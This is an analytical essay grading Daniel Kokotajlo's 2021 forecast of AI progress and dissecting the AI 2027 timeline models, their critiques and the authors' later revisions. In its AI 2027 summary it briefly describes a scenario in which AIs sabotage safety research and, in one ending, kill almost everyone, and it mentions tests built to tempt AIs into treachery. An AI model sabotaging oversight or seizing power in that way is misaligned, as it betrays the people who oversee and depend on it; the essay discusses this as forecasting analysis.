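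In a score of this kind, a prediction that came true too early counts much the same as one that came true too late. The direction of the errors matters more than the total for judging whether Kokotajlo expects things too soon. The table below lists the clearest misses from all five chapters, except the shopping agent.

| The story's claim | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| America and China fight over chips with export controls | 2024 | America restricted exports in late 2022 |
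| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero did so in late 2022, with a caveat |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Usage had passed this level by early 2026 |
| The chip shortage begins to ease | 2024 | It got worse |
| AI propaganda becomes a mass phenomenon | 2024 to 2026 | No visible rise on that scale |
| Political camps live on separate internets | 2026 | Some partisan platforms, but no separate internets |
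| AI companions play video games with their users | 2026 | Not a normal feature of AI assistants |

Events moved faster than the story in the first three rows, and in the other four they moved more slowly or didn't happen. But the three early results are less impressive than they look.

Collier and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, both treat Kokotajlo as having placed export controls about two years too late. His text says that in 2024 the US and China "are in" a full-on chip battle, which was true, but it doesn't say when the battle began. A strict grader could therefore mark the claim right, while a reader asking whether he foresaw the 2022 controls could mark it wrong.

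Cicero came earlier than the story predicted, but without the general ability that Kokotajlo had used a Diplomacy AI to represent. Meta built it for one game, whereas the story's Diplomacy technology goes on to produce useful assistants. As Kokotajlo remembers it, Meta kept Cicero anonymous because people who knew they were playing an AI could talk it into giving away its resources.

Reasoning models are a better example of faster progress. In the story, companies wait until 2025 to concentrate on making models run longer before they answer. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length in text before answering. The story was several months late on a development that turned out to be very important, which supports the grader's impression that Kokotajlo had been, if anything, "under-optimistic on capabilities".

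He was too optimistic about chips when he predicted "lots of new fabs". The grader, relying on a Wikipedia list, counted seven new factories that came online between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier adds that nearly all the factories then planned were late, and that the shortage had intensified, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need.

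Collier suggested that this was part of a pattern in which people who predict early dates for AI get the software right but forget how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed. He said he used to believe this but now considers it a myth, and that he had slightly underestimated how fast AI would spread through society. Collier pointed out that she had asked about physical things, not the spread of AI. He answered that factories were one example among many, that he had never predicted robots everywhere, and that he had said self-driving cars weren't coming soon.

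He has a point, since one miss on factories doesn't establish a pattern. Self-driving cars are mixed evidence, however, because the story's claim was about 2023, and by the time of the interview Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities. Almost everything in the late group needed large institutions to build or reorganise something. Chip factories needed years of construction, and the separate internets needed political movements to build their own email and payment systems. A reader had warned Kokotajlo in 2021 that cultural changes and a divided internet sounded likely to take ten years, not one. Kokotajlo conceded at the time that predicting a complete right-wing internet by 2024 was probably too bold.

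The story also includes a small political claim that the graders don't discuss. In the 2024 chapter, campaigns use AI persuasion heavily "in the lead-up to Harris’ election". Most people would take this to mean that Kamala Harris wins. She did become the Democratic candidate, which few people would have predicted with confidence in 2021, but she lost the election.

### How Kokotajlo graded himself

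Nobody appears to have checked the 2025 and 2026 chapters claim by claim, and no determined opponent seems to have scored any part of the story. The fullest review of the later chapters is the Asterisk interview, in which Kokotajlo grades his own predictions with help from an interviewer who had already called them "frighteningly accurate". The interview took place early in 2026, before most of the year that the last chapter covers.

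Several of the later predictions scored well. Kokotajlo equates the story's "bureaucracies" with the agent frameworks programmers now use. He also predicted that safety researchers would build artificial situations to tempt AIs into treachery, and that people would argue about the confusing results. Collier says that this "certainly happened a lot in 2025". As a kind of control, Kokotajlo had added that people could also get the AIs to explain that Islam is true, which would show how little such demonstrations prove. He tried this briefly on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. Kokotajlo and Collier both thought the prediction that the age of AI assistants would begin in 2026 was on target.

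A few smaller predictions failed. One was that a LessWrong post written mostly by an AI would score more than 100 points from readers in 2025. Neither scorer could remember such a post.

In a 2025 comment he still defended the Diplomacy forecast, guessing that ordinary chatbots would lose to human experts but would start to win if they could train on lots of games against people, as he had originally said. By the time of the interview he called the idea that games would lead to useful agents "totally wrong". Companies had instead trained their models on mathematics, coding and web research. In February 2025, before his video game prediction came due, he acknowledged that he had overrated those too. He later said that a model needs to process an enormous amount of visual data to follow most games, which costs far more than the feature would earn, and that he should have done more rough arithmetic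 on the business side.

His predictions about propaganda were harder to score. Late in 2022 he said he was a bit less worried about it but wasn't sure why, and suggested that he might just be in a better mood. Later he read a long article arguing that censorship in America had grown since 2016, but he didn't claim it as support. He noted that government agencies were only beginning to think about using ChatGPT for such work, and concluded that he had been mostly wrong about how fast this would happen.

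In the interview he said that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He considered whether powerful organisations had been slower to misuse AI than he feared, but decided he was no longer sure. He also suggested that technology companies had stopped trying to steer political debate, and that some had changed sides. He said the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising, or it might be negligible, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He ended by agreeing that he was probably just wrong.

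When the newsletter Second Thoughts quoted his admission about propaganda in an article on "AI 2027", he replied that the admission concerned the 2021 story and that the newer scenario didn't really show AI propaganda happening by mid-2026. The correction was fair, but the 2021 miss is still relevant to how far one should trust his forecasts about society, since he wrote both stories by much the same method.

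Kokotajlo graded his prediction of a divided internet more strictly over time. In early 2022 the fundraising site GoFundMe froze donations to protesting Canadian truckers, and their supporters moved to a Christian competitor. He counted this as an example of the trend he had predicted. In February 2025 he admitted that his fictional Mormon-built internet "totally didn't happen", but added, half joking, that Musk had bought Twitter and Trump had created Truth Social, so perhaps things were basically on track. He immediately offered the counterexample that Twitter still had many left-wing users. In the interview he used the same fact to explain why the prediction had failed.

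Partial credit for X and Truth Social would in any case have been too generous. In the story, separate email, payment and news systems exist because AI has made censorship and propaganda so effective. People started partisan social networks before AI had that effect, for ordinary political reasons. Collier raised this difference in cause in the interview, and Kokotajlo accepted that the split "didn't need the technological push".

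### A forecast reversed and half restored

Kokotajlo changed his mind most often about "chatbot class consciousness", the story's forecast that users' tastes would lead chatbots to talk about their pain and an unjust system.

In October 2023 he reversed this forecast. He still thought he had been right about what users wanted, since many disliked the restricted mainstream chatbots. But he had not foreseen that only a handful of large companies would control the best models. With so little competition, they could all train their chatbots to avoid the subject, and most people would keep using the best models anyway. He now expected the companies to win, and admitted he could probably have worked this out in 2021 if he had thought longer.

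Kokotajlo later wondered whether the original forecast had been correct after all, because of two developments. Anthropic had published a "constitution", a long document describing the character it wants its model Claude to have, and xAI was trying to make its chatbot Grok less conventional. In the interview he called the prediction partly right and partly wrong. Collier objected that both companies seemed to have acted from conviction, not because the market rewarded it. Kokotajlo replied that the market could still favour their choice and lead others to copy it. He said that if OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's approach during 2026, that would be market forces in action. A little later he agreed that he had probably put too much weight on those forces.

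He also declined some credit. In 2025 some users and their chatbots developed a shared mystical language about spirals, which Collier raised as the closest match to what he had described. He called it a good example of the phenomenon, but said he hadn't foreseen that such conversations would end up in later models' training data and so reinforce themselves.

He had a good reason to reverse his forecast in 2023, because he had noticed a missing step in his argument. His later, partial return to the original forecast is harder to assess. There were still only a few leading companies, so his 2023 objection still applied, but two of them had behaved differently than he expected. As worded in 2021, the prediction was at best half right, because typical chatbots in early 2026 weren't denouncing the system.

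### The story and the five questions

Kokotajlo published his markers years in advance, so they pass the first of the five tests, but he sometimes remembers the text as more accurate than it was. In the interview he said he had predicted that 2025 would bring good AI agents that could use their own computers and browse the internet. The 2025 chapter of *What 2026 looks like* doesn't mention computer use or browsing, and assistants that can do such things arrive in 2026. He remembered a prediction that was, if anything, too slow as one that was exactly on time. He also said he had expected chatbots to deny at first that they had feelings. In the text they at first say all sorts of inconsistent things, and only some companies try to stop them from claiming feelings. These changes are small, but both favour him, and Tetlock's experts also misremembered in their own favour.

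The 2025 evaluation does less well on the second question, about keeping to the wording. It gives the same score, 1, to near misses and to claims too vague to judge, so readers can't tell from its table how many of the nine partly right claims came true a few months late and how many have no clear answer.

On the third question, Kokotajlo changed his views in the direction of the evidence. He became less worried about propaganda and dropped his prediction about video games. In the interview he didn't connect any of these results with his date for AGI, and for most of them he had no reason to. A divided internet is about as likely if AGI comes in 2028 as if it comes in 2045. Faster progress in reasoning models, however, would have been a reason to move the date earlier.

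Collier asked him how much the story's success should persuade her that he is generally right, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that "AI 2027" covers fewer years but required predicting more technological changes, including AIs that keep learning while they work and an explosion in the speed of AI research. He has said elsewhere that the later scenario feels more speculative to him than the 2021 story did when he wrote it.

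*On AI 2027* also notes that many of the 2021 predictions were slightly off in timing or detail, and that these small errors could add up. The predictions in the table above that missed their dates were off by two or three years. Errors of that size matter little in a story about the general course of five years, but a scenario that goes from better coding agents to superintelligence within about a year has no room for even one.

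On the fifth question, whether he treated hits and misses alike, his record is mixed but better than one might expect from an author grading himself. He said that he "got lucky" with the exact years of some of his successes, a concession that Tetlock's experts hardly ever made. But he also allowed that his propaganda prediction might have come true without anyone being able to see it. He would hardly have accepted that argument from the anonymous sceptic he pressed in December 2022 to say exactly how many steps make up a long attention span.

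## AI 2027: what its authors predicted and believed in April 2025

Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel he had abandoned in 2022. Lifland had already written a first draft early that year, and the team published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company called OpenBrain, which stands for whichever American developer is ahead. In the scenario, companies in 2025 advertise AI agents that can order a burrito but ask you to confirm the purchase, like the USB stick errand in the 2022 argument. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that help with AI research. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, fully automates coding. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research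 than any human. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, follows by early 2028, according to Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten.

Staff then find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. The story has an ending for each choice. If the company doesn't slow down, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. If it slows down for a few months and switches to safer methods, its AIs turn out to be loyal.

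### The dated predictions

Many of the claims that a grader could check are in the footnotes. The main ones are:

| Date in the scenario | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs |
| Mid-2025 | Agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks (Operator scored 38%, skilled non-experts about 70%) |
| Late 2025 | The leading company has spent $100 billion on a network of data centres that draws 2 gigawatts |
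| Late 2025 | Its latest public model took 10²⁷ operations to train, fifty times as many as GPT-4 |
| End of 2025 | AI companies' revenues have tripled in a year, the leader is worth $1 trillion, and yearly spending on data centres has doubled to $400 billion |
| Early 2026 | AI makes the leader's algorithmic progress 50% faster |
| Early 2026 | Agents score 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench (hacking) and 1.3 on RE-Bench (AI research engineering) |
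| Mid-2026 | China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is six months behind |
| Late 2026 | The stock market has risen 30% in the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
| January 2027 | AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder; algorithmic progress is 4 times as fast |
| September 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher; algorithmic progress is 50 times as fast |

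These are much better markers than "the hype is building". However, AI 2027 gave the benchmark scores without ranges, so a grader can measure the size of a miss but not how much it should surprise the authors.

The research speed-up matters most for the date of AGI, because the scenario's events in 2027 depend on it. It is also the hardest claim to check, since "50% faster" compares a company's progress with what it would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Outsiders could also easily miss the effect. AI 2027 assumes that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and extra computing power for the rest, so making algorithmic progress 50% faster speeds up overall progress by only 25%.

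Most of the acceleration comes after March 2027. The speed-up rises from fourfold that month to 25-fold in August and 50-fold in September. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 could therefore accept most of the table up to late 2026, just as readers with long timelines had accepted most of the 2021 story.

### What the authors believed

By the time of publication, everyone on the team had a median later than the story's date. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the project began, and he still gave that year in January 2025, but in February he announced that it was now 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's record, he said he had "lots of reasons", the main one being the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. He added that he probably found it convincing because events such as the slowdown in pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text)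 had already shaped his intuitions.

He announced this move publicly two months before the scenario appeared. None of its predictions had come due by then, so the move can't have been an excuse for missing one.

Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast came from his view in 2024 that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks, which require them to notice their own mistakes and change course. Companies had hardly begun to train for this, so he thought increasing training by a few more factors of ten might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark whose trend line reached the top score later than 2027.

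In a comment under the forum edition of *AI 2027*, one of the authors wrote that the team had formed its timelines and mostly finished the story before METR published its graph of time horizons, which later became the most familiar argument for the scenario. The author added that new results were already above METR's exponential trend. The team could reasonably count those results as support for its forecast, but it would then also have to count later results below its own curve as evidence against the forecast.

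The published forecasts didn't set the story's dates. Lifland said in the interview that they influenced the spacing between milestones but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning. The authors also included some unlikely events, because a story that picks the most likely outcome every month would contain nothing very strange, even if something very strange had a 3% chance of happening each month. Lifland thought the specific goals the AIs acquire in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

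Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, so he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. His probability is sometimes reported as about 40%, which is consistent with that median but doesn't follow from it. Lifland's median was 2031, so his probability was also below 50%, and presumably well below. Alexander called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

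In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues did not mention on the front page of AI 2027 that 2027 was their modal year. They described the story there as their "best guess" and predictive accuracy as their goal. They added a note about the modal year only in November, when people were already arguing about the title.

### Lifland's route to 2031

Lifland had not always expected AGI soon. The AI Futures Project's record gives his medians and his reasons for changing them:

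| Date | AGI median | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on MATH and on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He no longer remembers exactly, but probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | At least partly, he had spent time around people with earlier dates |
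| December 2024 | 2032 | Drafts of his own model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AIs did better on RE-Bench than he would have guessed |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished models gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |

The 2021 figure is for "transformative AI" rather than AGI, and it is approximate because he said only that his view was roughly similar to another forecaster's. Still, it is evidence that he did not start with his conclusion.

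All five revisions went in the same direction, which suggests, as with Kokotajlo's earlier revisions, that he had been reacting too slowly. In 2021 he had discounted the views of people in AI safety because they tended to expect AGI early, but in mid-2024 he moved his date partly because he was spending time with them. They may well have known things he didn't, but spending time together can also lead members of a group to share the same mistakes. Lifland moved towards Kokotajlo, and Kokotajlo then moved a year towards Lifland because of Lifland's argument, so their agreement that AGI might be close shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

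### The first model: extending METR's trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario, made the case for the scenario's dates using two models of when the leading company would have a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and worked part-time as an intern at METR.

Their definition requires that the company be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. On average, the agents must complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They don't have to decide which experiments are worth running. A company with 100 research engineers would therefore need to be able to run 3,000 agents, which could do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

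The first model, time-horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. It then estimates how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs and how quickly the horizon doubles.

The two forecasters disagreed widely about the first of these. Lifland thought an AI would have to complete real projects that take the best people six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, because those tasks are tidier than real work and METR had not timed the best experts. Jurkovic's figure was a month and a half. These figures are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. They agreed on a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the faster pace since 2024.

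Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were similar. The table below gives the arrival dates implied by their central estimates, counting from March 2025 and leaving out all other adjustments.

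| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Doublings needed | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Arrival if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Spring 2031 | Late 2028 |
| Arrival if each doubling takes 10% less time | Spring 2028 | Summer 2027 |

So the choice of curve changes Lifland's date by three years.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than the public can use. Finally, it includes a speedup in AI research from AI itself, which grows as the milestone approaches. With Lifland's central values, this speedup roughly halves the wait. The simulation draws the uncertain inputs at random thousands of times, and the median date was in 2027 for both forecasters. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039.

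The strongest argument for expecting superexponential growth is that an AI better than the best humans at everything should succeed at tasks of any length, which would give it an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point growth has to be faster than exponential. Lifland also thinks that an AI needs to learn fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. But even if both arguments are right, they don't establish when growth becomes superexponential, and a change in 2035 would not support a forecast of 2027. In the AXRP interview, Lifland called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations.

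### The second model: a benchmark and seven gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second model, benchmarks and gaps, the argument that had also moved Kokotajlo's forecast to 2028. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best, and the median person scored 0.66 in eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when an AI would reach 1.5, about the best human's score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which gave a date in 2026.

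An AI at that level still couldn't replace a company's programmers, so the model adds up the remaining gaps. Each figure is how many months it would take to close that gap at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
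| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also supplied estimates. Their total is much larger, and a good part of the difference comes from work without automatic feedback. On RE-Bench an AI can check its score repeatedly, while a real engineer may get a vague description and no tests. Lifland's intuition was that an AI capable of long projects with feedback would adapt fairly easily. He admitted, though, that AIs had repeatedly surprised him by improving on easily marked tasks while making less difference to real work than he had expected.

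As in the first model, AI assistance shortens the total. These are the resulting medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

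The last row shows each forecaster's actual belief, after allowing for things the models leave out. Lifland added two years or more because the models might be flawed or incomplete, and one more year to get from a superhuman coder to AGI. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's reasons for adding a year, which include government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and companies that have setbacks or other priorities.

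In an update dated 7 May 2025, five weeks after publication, Lifland revised both models. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. The most important change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. No new AI system or test result prompted these shifts of 18 and 15 months, so they show roughly how much the dates depended on modeling choices.

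### What titotal found

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the models, after showing it to Lifland to check for errors. Much of it was about the superexponential curve.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite about 45 months after the start, near the end of 2028. After that the formula stops making sense, and when titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. This doesn't necessarily invalidate the model, which uses the curve only until it reaches the required horizon. But the predicted date depends largely on the 10% figure, which Lifland and Jurkovic had treated as exactly known.

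The date on which the curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around the middle of 2026. On Lifland's central values, this change adds almost 36 doublings but delays the superexponential arrival by only eight months. The change had much more effect on the exponential runs, and the overall median moved to 2035. The problem was therefore confined to the superexponential part of the model, but much of the case for 2027 rested on that part.

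Lifland answered that anyone who lowered the starting horizon by so much should also think superexponential growth less likely, because the arguments for it are stronger when AIs can already do long tasks. This is reasonable, and in the May update he made superexponential growth less likely to start early than later. Still, it is odd that a forecast supposedly based on measurements would have given nearly the same early dates with a very different measurement.

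Past data can't settle which curve is right. To show this, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

The critique also found that the simulation never used the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench. The forecasters had entered their own ranges instead. Lifland's range for when AIs would score 1.5 on RE-Bench ran to January 2031, although the fitted curve gave 2026.

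Another objection concerned the formula for AI's contribution to research. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had added between 3% and 30%. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in this part of the code. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI was supposed to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The bug made the model's median about nine months too early. The intended formula can't produce titotal's result, because its multiplier never falls below 1, however far back one runs it.

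### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, which relied on companies releasing new models sooner after training than they used to. Titotal had pointed out that this shorter delay would make recent progress look faster than it was. They agreed to explain that the RE-Bench dates included their own adjustments, and accepted that the benchmark perhaps didn't belong in the model. Lifland apologised for putting the May update on the website without announcing it. He said they hadn't had time to look closely at the objection about the research speed-up, where the bug was.

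They defended the superexponential curve as plausible but agreed that their choice of formula was fairly arbitrary. They also defended using judgement where data is missing. Lifland argued that no model of AGI can avoid this, and that theirs was still the least bad available. He thought even someone very confident that growth isn't inherently superexponential should put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. His revised models gave a chance of about 25% to 40%.

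When another critic suggested that the authors had tuned the inputs to fit their intuitions, Lifland said he had tried not to but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that having so many adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the forecasts. He said he hadn't explicitly considered a prominent warning before and might now add one, but he hesitated because some readers might then think the forecast useless. The April text on the Alignment Forum, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, opens without one. In December 2025 the website version gained a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

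Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the team's overall median, but later edited his reply to say it plausibly would.

### The graph that didn't come from the model

The authors' clearest concession was about a graph in AI 2027 that extended METR's time horizons along a steep curve to early 2027. It appeared beside the explanation of why they expected a superhuman coder at that time. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph with new AI models added. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo noted that a new result was consistent with the curve, but warned that it was far too early to tell.

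Neither model had produced the curve. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the models used 10%. The original version also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. He then compared it with the simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it wasn't representative. He apologised and promised to fix it in future.

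The difference between 10% and 15% matters because people used the graph to decide whether AI was on schedule. If both curves start at 15 minutes in March 2025 with a first doubling of 4.5 months, then 18 months later the 80% time horizon should be about 7 hours on the 10% curve and about 12 hours on the 15% curve, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. On a plain exponential it should be 4 hours. A new AI with a horizon of 10 hours would be well ahead of the 10% curve but behind the 15% curve.

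The graph error doesn't affect the scenario's written predictions, which a grader can take directly from the text. But whether a milestone counts as late also depends on whose date the grader uses. A superhuman coder that arrived in mid-2029 would be more than two years late by the scenario's date, about a year late by Jurkovic's median and about a year early by Lifland's.

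## How the authors' dates moved later, July 2025 to January 2026

In July 2025, three months after "AI 2027" appeared, Lifland moved his date for AGI later by two years. Kokotajlo followed in August, and both had revised their dates again by January 2026. The table below draws on the list of past forecasts that the AI Futures Project published that month. Both men use "AGI" to mean what the project calls TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

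| Date | Forecaster | AGI median | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | Starting point | – |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | Starting point | – |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the April model, and "downlift" | Corrected modelling and new evidence |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | Someone else's argument about new evidence |
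| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | About 2030 | Events were moving more slowly than the scenario | New evidence |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from a new model | Corrected modelling |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | The finished model, plus his own adjustments | Mostly corrected modelling |
| January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The finished model, plus his own adjustments | Mostly corrected modelling |

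Some of these entries may not be revisions. The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so its graph shows Lifland's date moving half a year earlier between November and January, though he may only have stated it more precisely. Kokotajlo's "around 2030" in November may also be his August figure stated less precisely.

The passage of time without AGI explains very little of the rest. Suppose Kokotajlo had given AGI a 3% chance of arriving between April 2025 and January 2026, and a 15% chance of arriving in the year around his median. Nine months without AGI would then have moved his median by about five weeks, but it moved by about two and a half years.

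### The argument that moved Kokotajlo in August

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave his assessment in the group's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year he had thought progress might be very fast, because companies were about to do far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). He thought the best 50% time horizon might reach about eight hours by August.

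The time horizons METR measures doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress was faster than the historical trend but slower than the pace Greenblatt had thought plausible. He suspected that most of the acceleration was a single jump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3.

He expected horizons to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, AIs would reach an 80% time horizon of one month of work in about four years, and he thought automation might then start to speed up AI research substantially. (Four years is between eight and nine doublings, which implies a horizon of about 26 minutes in August 2025.) Reaching one month by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected AIs to need more than another year before they could do all research engineering,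 and perhaps three to eighteen months after that before they could do all AI research.

Greenblatt therefore cut his probability that AIs would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The larger cut for 2029 makes sense because that forecast depended more on the burst of progress that didn't happen.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. The concern is reasonable because people readily overreact to weak evidence, but Greenblatt was also relying on METR's results from earlier in 2025.

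Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of the argument but gave an earlier date, the end of 2029. According to Greenblatt, Kokotajlo saw about a 35% chance that time horizons would double twice as fast as the 170-day trend because of superexponential growth. Greenblatt put this at 10% or 15%. He said their other main disagreement was over how long it would take to get from one-month tasks to full automation of research engineering, which he estimated at about two years.

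### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Lifland's "downlift" is a play on "uplift", the factor by which AI tools speed up human work. He was almost certainly referring to a trial METR published in July 2025, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average they had five years' experience with their project, which had over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed jobs the project needed, mostly bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet,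 which were among the best models available. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The participants completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The tasks took 19% longer when participants could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among the outside experts METR had asked to predict the result, economists expected a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%.

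The raw difference was 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder by the programmers' own estimates. The researchers corrected for this and got 19%. They also checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For instance, the programmers already knew their code very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the result, since those who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount.

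Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this result. It was consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and much of the programming at AI companies may be closer to that kind of work. They also had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often correctly implement the core of tasks like those in the study but left out tests and documentation.

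The trial still mattered for AGI dates, because much of the case for 2027 relied on AI speeding up its own development. The April time-horizon model assumed that AI was already making research about 10% faster. Programmers in the trial took 19% longer with AI, which means they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, though they thought they were working at 1.25 times. This makes the 10% assumption look less secure, but doesn't directly contradict it, because coding is only part of research.

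The gap between believed and measured productivity probably mattered more than the slowdown, because most other evidence on how much AI helped inside AI companies came from employees estimating their own productivity. In December, the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which Anthropic researchers claimed to have more than doubled theirs. It mentioned METR's trial as a reason for doubt and concluded only that AI was probably speeding up the researchers' work to some extent.

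Lifland didn't say how much of his two-year move in July came from the trial and how much from corrections to the model. If much of it came from the trial, he gave a lot of weight to 16 programmers using tools that soon went out of date. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that a later METR study had found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought even those figures were too low because of who was willing to take part.

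### Correcting the April model

The other reason for Lifland's July revision was a set of corrections to the April model. Some came from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), and others from another critic, Peter Johnson, whom the project also paid $500.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo later calculated the combined effect of the May update and the bug in the research speed-up. With Lifland's inputs, the two pushed the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder back 27 months, to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

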